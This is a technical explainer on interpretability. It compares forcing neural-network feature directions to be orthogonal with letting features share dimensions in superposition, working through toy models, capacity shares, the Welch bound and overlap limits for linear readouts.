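# Forcing concepts to be orthogonal versus storing them in superposition

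## Why orthogonal directions run out and overlapping ones do not

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of d numbers, called activations, where d is the layer's width. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. Most of it treats the list as a vector in d-dimensional space, the sum of simpler vectors that each represent one concept, or property of the input. Vectors are easiest to tell apart when they are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). A d-dimensional space has room for only d orthogonal vectors, but it can hold far more that are almost orthogonal. Some researchers therefore argue that forcing a model to keep its concepts orthogonal makes it easier to read and steer, but less capable.

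### Activations as sums of features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give "is written in French" and "contains a dog" as examples. A concept is a feature that people have named. On any one input, feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the property is absent. It also has a feature direction wᵢ, the vector that the network adds to the activations when the property is present. With m features in all, the activation vector h is

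h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

For example, a language model's activations at the word "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*). The idea that real networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the hypothesis requires only the step from feature values to activations to be linear, so the features themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input.

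A readout is a procedure that recovers a feature's value from h. The simplest kind, a linear readout, takes the inner product of h with a probe vector v: multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results. For two vectors of length one, the inner product is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, split the result into two parts:

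v·h = (v·wᵢ)fᵢ + the sum of (v·wⱼ)fⱼ over all other features j

The first part is the signal. The rest is interference, the error that other features add to the reading of feature i because their directions overlap with the probe.

The unit vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.1, 0.995) have an inner product of 0.1. If feature 2 has the value 1 and feature 1 is absent, then h = w₂, and a probe along w₁ returns 0.1 instead of 0. Ignoring every reading below 0.5 would remove this error. But in a wider layer, ten such features might be active together, each overlapping w₁ by 0.1. Their contributions would add up to 1.0, which is above the threshold even though feature 1 is absent. (If the overlaps had random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving an error of around 0.3.) The error therefore depends on both the size of the overlaps and k, the number of features active on one input.

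### The cap at d

The proof that orthogonal directions run out is short, and *Orthogonal and orthonormal bases*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the main step. Let w₁, …, wₚ be nonzero and mutually orthogonal, and suppose that some weighted sum of them is zero:

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₚwₚ = 0

Taking the inner product of both sides with w₁ eliminates every term except the first, leaving c₁(w₁·w₁) = 0. Since w₁ is not zero, c₁ must be zero. The same step works for every other weight, so the vectors are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a combination of the rest. A space of d dimensions holds at most d linearly independent vectors, so p ≤ d.

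Overlapping features can be read out without interference as long as their directions are linearly independent, which is possible for up to d features. In the example above, the corrected probe (1, −0.1005) returns 1 on w₁ and 0 on w₂, so it isolates feature 1 completely. Orthogonal features need no correction because each feature's own direction serves as its probe. With m > d features, no set of probes can isolate every feature, because the table of products vᵢ·wⱼ would need ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a table has rank m, but vectors in d dimensions can only produce a table of rank d or less.

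The number of nearly orthogonal directions that can fit in a layer grows exponentially with its width. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that when few features are active at once, linear readouts can recover them to within a small error. Elhage and colleagues use the word superposition for storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Prieto and colleagues make the definition exact with two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. The second condition is harder to meet, because it is easy to choose overlapping directions but hard to tell from a sum which of them were added.

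In a trained network nobody knows the feature directions in advance. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes

z = σ(Eh + b), and then ĥ = Dz + c

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, usually many more than d, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero, for instance by keeping only the K largest. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets until ĥ is close to h. The columns of D are then candidate feature directions, though a close reconstruction does not guarantee that they match the network's own.

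### Orthogonal, aligned with neurons, uncorrelated

Orthogonality is easy to confuse with alignment to single neurons. In a layer of two neurons, suppose feature 1 points along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Either feature now drives the second neuron to 0.71, so that neuron alone can't be used to tell them apart. But the inner product of the two directions is still zero, and a probe along either one returns the exact value of its feature, even when both are active.

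Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic. Every neuron in the rotated layer is polysemantic, but the layer has no superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, argues that researchers and grantmakers often conflate the two. The distinction matters in practice because rotating the layer back removes the polysemanticity when features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, while no rotation helps when features outnumber dimensions. Many methods for "disentangling" representations assume fewer underlying variables than dimensions, so they address only the easier case.

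Orthogonality, a property of directions, can also be confused with a lack of correlation, which is a property of the data. Two features are uncorrelated if knowing the value of one does not help to predict the other by a straight-line rule. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an example with five features that were exactly orthogonal in 20 dimensions but correlated, because one tended to fire alongside each of the other four. On average, two features were active. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average, and training moved it away from that solution by mixing the direction of the co-occurring feature into the other four. Their benchmark of artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), has separate controls for the overlap of directions and the correlation of features.

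Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the coordinates of the activations uncorrelated and gives each the same variance. It changes the angles between feature directions but does not necessarily make them right angles. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) treats whitening as one choice of coordinates among many. If the next step in a network is linear, one can apply any invertible linear map to a layer and undo it in the following weights without changing the network's output. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, such a change left every prediction intact but shifted the cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors by 0.13 on average. Whether two features are orthogonal therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, but the limit of d mutually orthogonal directions holds in all of them, because an invertible map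 cannot add dimensions.

### The argument that orthogonality costs capability

Elhage and colleagues judged that getting rid of superposition might be fairly achievable but would carry "a large performance cost". Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable model needs more features than its layers have dimensions.
2. Mutual orthogonality caps the number of features in a layer at d.
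3. Overlap is cheap when features are sparse, that is, when k is small compared with m.
4. So forced orthogonality makes a model give up features that it could have kept at little cost, and this lowers its capability.

The cap on orthogonal directions is a theorem, but the claim that models need more features than dimensions is empirical. The best reason for believing it is the amount of rare detail that language models contain. Elhage and colleagues used themselves as an example. Models have information about them, even though people with such a modest public presence presumably turn up in fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A layer that used a whole dimension for each such person would soon run out of dimensions. But no one has a complete list of a real model's features, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents the excess of features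 over dimensions as a hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues work through a simple case in which overlap causes little error. Two independent features share a single dimension in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each is present, with the value 1, with probability p. The decoder reports feature 1 if h is positive and feature 2 if h is negative. It is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, this happens for one input in ten thousand, and the expected squared error over both features is 0.0002. A layer that used the dimension only for feature 1 and always reported feature 2 as absent would have an error of 0.01, fifty times as much. At p = 0.5, the two errors are equal.

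That saving depends on the decoder. In this example, any linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are, so the later layers must be able to filter out interference. The saving also depends on which features occur together, because features that often fire at once will often interfere, whatever their individual frequencies. But Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between correlated features can also be useful. They trained small autoencoders to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in passages of text, and the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped in a way that helped to reconstruct "Christmas" when "December" was present. Forcing related features to be orthogonal could therefore remove this help with reconstruction as well as the saving.

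I would expect

 the conclusion to hold at a fixed width, and Elhage and colleagues limit it in much the same way. Computation is the real constraint on a model, they note, and the number of neurons matters only because most designs tie the two together. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of their neurons on each input, loosen that tie and might afford more dedicated dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also argue that training should settle where a slight change in superposition barely alters the error, so that a model could lose a little of it almost for free. The argument therefore bears hardest on full orthogonality. It has much less force against a scheme that reserves directions for a handful of concepts, or one that merely keeps overlaps small.

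### What orthogonality would buy, and how to measure it

Orthogonal directions help with steering as well as with clean readout. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding, removing or swapping a feature in its activations. When two features' directions overlap, steering one also changes the reading of the other. In the example with an inner product of 0.1, adding five units of w₂ raises the reading of feature 1 by 0.5. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) pursue near-orthogonality so that they can change one concept without altering the effects of the others.

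Removal has the same problem. Deleting everything along w₂ lowers feature 1's reading from 1 to 0.99, which hardly matters, but deleting a hundred mutually orthogonal directions that each overlap w₁ by 0.1 would erase feature 1 completely. Fraser and Wielopolski, in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, place chosen concepts at known positions during training so that they can suppress a concept temporarily or delete it permanently. Elhage and colleagues had a more ambitious goal, a complete list of a model's features. With orthogonal directions, one could find a feature, subtract it and search the remainder for the next. A complete list would help to support claims that a model lacks some harmful mechanism.

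To compare these benefits with the loss in capability, we need to measure both. Capability is how well a model does its task, measured by its average error on data outside its training set and its scores on tests such as mathematics problems. Legibility has three parts, which need separate tests. Readout accuracy is how well a probe recovers a feature's value. Describability is how well a description in words predicts when the feature is active. Isolation is the degree to which an edit to one feature changes only the intended behaviour.

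A good score on one of these measures does not guarantee a good score on another. Shi and colleagues note that a network may not use a feature that people can describe well. They also found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A high score can therefore be weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. The seven cases below start with a toy network small enough to inspect in full and end with language models whose training penalises overlap.

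## A toy network that chooses between dedicated and shared dimensions

Researchers had suspected that networks store more features than they have dimensions, but nobody had clearly demonstrated it until 2022, when Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did so with networks small enough to draw. They invented the features and their statistics, so they knew every feature direction exactly and could see which features a network kept, which it dropped and which overlapped. The argument that forcing features to be orthogonal reduces a network's capability starts from these results.

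### The network and its error

The input is a list f of m feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, independently of the rest. Elhage and colleagues call 1 − p the sparsity, so 90% sparsity means p = 0.1. The network squeezes the m values into d numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wf, and then f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

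W is a table with d rows and m columns, and column i is the feature direction wᵢ. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to store it (researchers call such weights tied). The list b holds one constant offset, or bias, for each feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Output i is therefore a linear readout plus bᵢ, or zero if that sum is negative.

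Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the average over inputs of

I₁(f₁ − f₁′)² + I₂(f₂ − f₂′)² + … + Iₘ(fₘ − fₘ′)²

The importance Iᵢ is a multiplier that makes errors on some features count for more, because some features are more useful than others. A network classifying dog breeds, for example, gains more from detecting floppy ears than from most other details. The toy network "chooses" a layout only in the sense that training tends to find layouts with lower loss.

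Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term shrinks as more directions reach length one, which is the benefit of representing features. The second term grows with every overlap, positive or negative. In this linear network it never pays to store more than d features. The best solution keeps the d most important ones, however sparse the data.

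The ReLU changes the second term. When feature i is the only active feature and has the value 1, the interference becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap now adds no interference, because the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. A slightly negative bias removes small positive readings too. The remaining interference comes mostly from inputs with several active features, which become rarer as p falls.

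### From two directions to a pentagon

In the best-known of these experiments, the network has five features of decreasing importance and only two dimensions. When every feature is always active, the network learns orthogonal directions for the two most important features and does not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, in which the directions are exactly opposite, but still leaves out the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it represents all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

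The pentagon needs more filtering than the pairs. Each direction has an overlap of −0.81 with the two corners furthest from it, which the ReLU removes, and an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours, which the ReLU does not remove. A negative bias can remove the neighbours' readings, but it also makes features with values below 1 read too low. To remove those readings completely and still return 1 for a feature with the value 1, the network must lengthen its directions to a squared length of about 1.45 and set the biases to about −0.45. A feature with the value 0.5 then reads as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 reads as zero. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks use a milder version of this solution, with slightly negative biases and directions slightly longer than 1.

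Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20, behaved similarly. As sparsity rose, the less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones did so later.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the loss of these layouts in the extreme case where every input contains exactly one active feature. They proved that in two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, layouts at which a small change has no first-order effect on the loss. The table below gives the errors for six equally important features. The pentagon and hexagon values are theirs, and the other two follow from the variance of the features left out.

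| Layout in two dimensions | Features stored | Squared error per input |
|---|---|---|
| Two orthogonal directions | 2 | 0.194 |
| Two antipodal pairs | 4 | 0.097 |
| Regular pentagon | 5 | 0.062 |
| Regular hexagon | 6 | 0.048 |

Forcing orthogonality here makes the error four times as large as necessary. But no two features ever occur together in this setting, which is the most favourable case for sharing dimensions.

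Training does not always find the best layout. Elhage and colleagues had to train their two-dimensional networks several times and keep the run with the lowest loss, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, has trouble moving from one shape to another. Chen and colleagues saw the loss stay flat and then drop suddenly as the directions rearranged. A network can therefore store fewer features than its width allows, for reasons unrelated to orthogonality.

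### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the earlier example of two features, with the values 0 or 1, stored as h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). With p = 0.05, there are four possible inputs:

| Active features | Probability | h | Readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
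| Only feature 2 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

Only the last row contributes error, so the expected error is 2p², or 0.005. A network that stores only feature 1 and always reports feature 2 as absent has an expected error of p, or 0.05.

As Shi and colleagues point out, that comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because a network that drops a feature can do better than reporting zero. If it always reports the feature's average value, p, its error falls to p(1 − p), or 0.0475 at p = 0.05. Against this stronger baseline, the simple shared readout has lower error only when p is below 1/3, rather than 1/2. The shared layout can also improve. With its best weights and a small positive bias, its error is 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is lower than the error from dropping the feature at every p below 1/2. These changes matter little at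 p = 0.05, where sharing still reduces the error by a factor of almost ten.

A linear readout gets little of this benefit. The best linear prediction of f₁ from h is p + h/2. At p = 0.05 it returns 0.55 when feature 1 is active alone and −0.45 when feature 2 is active alone, so it can't attribute the signal to one feature without blaming the other for half of it. To see how much it explains, note that the variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), the variance of h is twice that, and the covariance of the two is p(1 − p). The squared correlation is then

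[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

This is the limit given earlier, and p cancels out of it. The simple ReLU readout explains 95% of the variance at p = 0.05. This matters for legibility because linear probes are the most common tool for finding out what a layer represents, and a feature can get a mediocre probe score even when the next layer can recover it almost perfectly.

The same conclusion holds when feature values vary between 0 and 1, as in the original network. Dropping a feature then adds its variance, p/3 − p²/4, to the expected loss. Storing it opposite another feature adds loss only when both are active, and then each reading is off by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss from this is p²/3, so pairing is better than dropping when p is below 4/7. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use this reasoning to show that a purely orthogonal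 layout is never the best one for sparse, independent features of equal importance. Adding one more feature to any layout with d orthogonal directions, pointing opposite an existing feature, removes loss proportional to p and adds loss proportional to p², so for small p it always lowers the total loss.

The break-even point also depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose that feature 1 has importance 1, feature 2 has importance I, and the network can store either one of them or both as a pair with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. Pairing then beats dropping feature 2 when I exceeds 2p/(4 − 5p). The second feature must be more than two thirds as important as the first at p = 0.5, but only about one thirty-seventh as important at p = 0.05. Elhage and colleagues mapped the same trade-off experimentally by varying the sparsity and the second feature's importance, which ranged from 0.1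 to 10, and training ten networks at each setting. The second feature was either not stored, paired with the first, or stored alone, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes.

The network can also store the sum of the two features in its single dimension. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath that shows this for a version without biases. When both features are common and important, the weights can settle near 0.71 with the same sign, and no readout can then recover which feature was present.

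### Three features in a plane

Two dimensions can hold three directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets both negative readings to zero, which gives the correct output for any positive t without a bias. Two dimensions can therefore store three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

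When two features are active at the same value t, the raw readings are t/2, t/2 and −t. The ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, which leaves the right two features at half their strength. A different decoder can recover the full values by subtracting the lowest of the three readings from each of them and multiplying the results by 2/3. This returns t, t and 0, and the method is exact whenever at most two features are active, whatever their values.

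When all three features are active at the same value, their vectors cancel and h is zero, just as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate such collisions with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3). The pink has 2/3 more of each colour, and only this kind of equal difference is lost in the plane. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is the best information to lose if features are equally important and sparse, because all three being active together is the least likely event. With p = 0.05, it happens on about one input in 8,000.

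Overlap therefore does two kinds of damage. A better readout can undo the first kind, which makes the network harder to interpret more than it limits what the network can do. The second kind destroys information, and how much harm it does depends on how often the colliding combinations of features occur. An orthogonal layout avoids both kinds for the features it keeps, but it always loses the third feature.

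### How a layer divides its dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i, its share of a dimension, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others has a share of 1, and a feature that the network ignores has a share of 0. In an antipodal pair of equal lengths, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. At 120 degrees, each gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a pentagon the squared overlaps add up to 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5. Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity in a slightly different form and called it feature dimensionality.

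The shares Cᵢ in a layer never add up to more than d. The inner products wᵢ·wⱼ form an m × m matrix of rank at most d, so its rows lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. When row i is scaled to length one, the square of its diagonal entry is Cᵢ. That entry cannot exceed the length of the projection onto the subspace of the unit vector along axis i. The squared lengths of these m projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most d.

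If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the share Cᵢ is also the fraction of feature i's variance that its raw reading wᵢ·h explains, before the bias and the ReLU. The pair's share of 1/2 is the same 1/2 that limited the linear readout above. The shares sum to at most d, so the raw readings can explain at most d features' worth of variance in total, however the layer arranges its directions. Sharing helps in these networks because the ReLU recovers more than the raw readings do. The share measures only geometry, so a feature with 2/5 of a dimension may be recovered almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on the data and the decoder.

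A feature gets a whole dimension, a fraction of one or nothing depending on its marginal benefit, which is how much the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more capacity. At the best allocation, all features with fractional shares have the same marginal benefit, since otherwise the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one to another. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that common level at a share of 1, and nothing if its marginal benefit is below that level even at a share of 0. Fractional shares require diminishing returns. If each small increase in capacity lowers the loss by more than the one before, the best allocation gives some features a whole dimension and the rest nothing, which is an orthogonal layout.

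To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model with a different task. Its target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₘxₘ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the network has only d squaring neurons with which to compute it. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss at the best bias is

(κ − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

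with the second sum again over pairs of different features. Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². It is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. A high kurtosis puts more weight on representing each feature correctly and leaves the penalty for interference unchanged.

Fractional shares appear only if κ is above 3. Below that value, the d most important features get one dimension each. Sparsity raises kurtosis: a feature that is active with probability p, and then spread evenly over a range centred on zero, has κ = 9/(5p). This passes 3 when p falls below 0.6, close to the 4/7 at which pairing began to pay in the two-feature calculation. Above the threshold, the best share is

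Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (κ − 3)

cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is a common threshold that makes the shares add up to d. At p = 0.05, κ is 36. A feature with importance λ or more then gets a whole dimension, one with half that importance gets 0.47 of a dimension, and one below about 0.06λ gets nothing. As κ approaches 3, the range of importances that leads to sharing shrinks to a point.

The two models divide dimensions among features differently. In the squaring network, shares change smoothly with importance, and all the overlapping features belong to one large group. In the original network, features tend to form small groups. When Elhage and colleagues trained it on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities, and individual shares clustered at fractions such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Each fraction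 corresponds to a shape formed by the feature directions, and different shapes occupied mutually orthogonal subspaces. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) later gave conditions under which features must separate into subspaces in this way. Scherlis and colleagues note that small groups are easier to interpret, because one can rotate the layer so that each neuron mixes only a few features.

An important feature does not always get a dedicated dimension either. Scherlis and colleagues found that in the original network, with six features in three dimensions, a feature sometimes shared dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their set-up, and Prieto and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together produce different layouts.

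Larger networks still tend to share dimensions. Guo and colleagues trained the original network on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active per input, and it represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they report. Narrow networks still left out many features, even though nothing distinguished those features from the ones they kept. Every feature had a direction once the width passed a threshold that grows roughly in proportion to k log(m/k), where m is the total number of features and k is the average number active. When some features were more common than others, the common ones took up more of the dimensions and had less interference.

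### Making one feature orthogonal to the rest

The number of dimensions is fixed, so a feature that gets more room leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they started with a pentagon of five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and varied how often one of them was active. Its neighbours moved away as it became more common and closer as it became rarer. When it was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Each feature had 2/5 of a dimension in the original pentagon, and each of the remaining four had 1/2 after the collapse, so the total stayed at 2.

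SONI (selective orthogonalisation via noise injection), which came out of a course project, is an attempt to control this reallocation. It is meant to move other features away from the direction of one safety-relevant concept while leaving the rest of the layer in superposition. SONI fine-tunes a network, which means training a finished network further, and adds random noise to h along the chosen feature's direction. The amount of noise depends on the angle between h and that direction. It is zero if they are at right angles or point exactly the same way, and large if they nearly align or point in opposite directions. Inputs whose activations partly overlap the chosen direction therefore become harder to reconstruct, and training can reduce the damage by rotating the other features away.

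The developers first tried SONI on a pentagon of five features with different importances. The chosen feature became orthogonal to two of the others, but the remaining two collapsed to almost nothing. One of those two was more important to the network's loss than the chosen feature.

Two features disappeared because the network had only two dimensions to divide among five features. Before fine-tuning, each feature had 2/5 of a dimension, so together they used up both. Afterwards the chosen feature had a whole dimension to itself, which left a single line at right angles to it. That line has room for one antipodal pair, so the other two survivors got about 1/2 each, and the total was again 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. The chosen feature gained 3/5 of a dimension and the other two survivors gained about 1/10 each, all of it from the two features that disappeared. Full orthogonality in the same plane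 would have eliminated three features, only one more than protecting a single feature did.

Giving one feature a dimension of its own seems to affect the other features much less in a wide layer. Raising its share from 1/2 to 1 takes half a dimension from the others, which is a quarter of a two-dimensional layer but only 1/200 of a layer with a hundred dimensions. SONI's results fit this expectation. It made the chosen feature nearly orthogonal to the rest in networks with 20, 400 and 1,600 features, and the larger networks needed less correction because directions in a wide layer are already nearly orthogonal.

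The developers describe the drop in performance as minimal in every case, including the pentagon, where two of the five features vanished. The drop can be small even when features vanish because the error is averaged over inputs on which most features are absent. With p = 0.05, completely losing a feature of importance 1 adds only about 0.016 to the loss. Anyone who judged the effect of orthogonality by average error alone could easily miss that a rare feature had vanished, and rare features are the ones that superposition lets a network fit in.

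SONI stopped working once the average input contained more than about one active feature. The length of the chosen direction then collapsed, and its overlap with other directions grew. This is probably because SONI measures the angle of the whole activation vector, which is the sum of all the active features. If the chosen feature and an orthogonal one are both active with the value 1, the sum lies at 45 degrees to the chosen direction and receives noise, even though there is no overlap to remove. In a wide layer with one active feature on average, about 63% of the inputs that contain the chosen feature also contain another. A language model would probably be well past this limit, since a word in a sentence can involve grammar, topic and tone at once. The developers have not yet tried SONI on a language model or tested whether it makes the protected feature easier to steer or delete.

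## How many features fit when overlap is bounded

A network's designers can let feature directions overlap but keep every overlap below a fixed limit, a compromise between forcing exact right angles and accepting whatever overlaps training produces. They do this by limiting the coherence μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between any two of the unit-length feature directions. Coherence ranges from 0 for orthogonal directions to 1 for an antipodal pair. Between these extremes, the number of features that fit depends on the limit, on how many features are active at once, and on the kind of readout.

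### The smallest possible overlap

When a layer has more features than dimensions, the Welch bound, which Welch published in 1974 in a paper on signals, sets a lower limit on the coherence:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The proof uses the m × m table of inner products wᵢ·wⱼ. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Its rank is at most d, so at most d of those eigenvalues are nonzero. If d numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least d(m/d)² = m²/d. Because the table is symmetric, the sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The diagonal entries contribute m, so the squares of the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries add up to at least m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d. Their average is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest square is at least the average.

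For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, which directions 120 degrees apart reach exactly. For five, the bound is 0.61, but the largest overlap in the pentagon is 0.81. The pentagon has the lowest possible average squared overlap, but its overlaps are unequal. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that a layout reaches the bound only if every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount.

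When m is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d and hardly depends on m. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, going from 8,192 features to a billion raises the bound only from 0.011 to 0.016. One layout that comes close to the bound combines the 4,096 coordinate axes with a second orthogonal basis in which every entry is 1/64 or −1/64 (such a basis exists whenever the width is a power of two). This gives 8,192 directions, no two of which overlap by more than 1/64, or about 0.016.

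### Exponentially many directions

The Welch bound sets a minimum on overlap but does not guarantee that a layout with a given overlap exists. The usual reference for existence is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which shows that points can be mapped into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. Applied to orthogonal vectors, it implies that the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with width. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove this using random signs in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

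Let every entry of every direction be 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a coin toss. Each direction then has length one, and the inner product of two directions is the average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, its size exceeds μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is less than m²exp(−dμ²/2). As long as this number is no greater than 1, some set of coin tosses must produce a layout that obeys the limit. One can therefore always fit

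m = exp(dμ²/4)

directions, rounded down. With d = 4,096, a limit of 0.1 allows about 28,000 directions and a limit of 0.2 allows about 6 × 10¹⁷. Below a limit of about 0.09, the formula gives fewer directions than the 4,096 that orthogonality allows, so random layouts are a poor choice for very strict limits. For looser limits, no layout can do very much better. Garg and colleagues point to a theorem by Alon, which implies that m can grow at most exponentially in dμ²log(1/μ), up to a constant factor.

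### Why small overlaps add up

Interference from all the active features adds up, as in the earlier example with ten of them, so a limit on each pair is not enough to limit the error. Suppose that feature values lie between −1 and 1 and that k features are active. If all their overlaps with feature i are at the limit and push in the same direction, the error in its reading is kμ. To guarantee an error below ε, a designer who knows only the coherence therefore needs

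μ < ε/k

This makes a loose limit much less attractive. The table shows the rule's results for a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a permitted error of 0.5, the largest error that a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 allows.

| Limit on overlap | Directions that surely fit | Active features with a guaranteed error below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 0.1 | about 28,000 | 4 |
| 0.15 | about 10 billion | 3 |
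| 0.2 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |

Stricter limits do not fully solve the problem, because when m is at least 2d, the Welch bound prevents μ from falling much below 1/√d. Shi and colleagues note that the rule can then guarantee an error below ε only if the width d is at least on the order of k²/ε².

Coherence also gives a guarantee for decoders that are not linear. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem, which they credit to Donoho and colleagues, that holds when

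k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Two different lists of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, then never produce the same activations. Suppose two such lists did. Their difference s would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the sum of the sᵢwᵢ would be zero. Let sᵢ be the entry with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product with wᵢ shows that the other entries, multiplied by their overlaps with wᵢ, must cancel sᵢ. But there are at most 2k − 1 of them, none larger than sᵢ in absolute value, so together they contribute at most (2k − 1)μ|sᵢ|, which is too little to cancel sᵢ when k satisfies the inequality.

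For the three directions 120 degrees apart, the theorem guarantees recovery of only one active feature. If values can be negative, two active features can cause a collision, because w₁ equals −w₂ − w₃. The earlier decoder could handle two active features in that layout only because the values were never negative.

### What a single linear readout needs

The rule μ < ε/k is one way to guarantee accurate readings, but a different layout might do better. Garg and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest width that allows accurate readings when the designer can choose a direction wᵢ and a separate probe vᵢ for every feature. The probes must recover every value to within ε on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

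A width of order k² log m is enough. The proof combines the two previous steps: use random directions, let each serve as its own probe, and set μ = ε/k. The coin-toss argument then requires a width of about

d = 4k² ln m / ε²

For a fixed k, this still allows the number of features to grow exponentially with d. But doubling the number of active features quadruples the required width.

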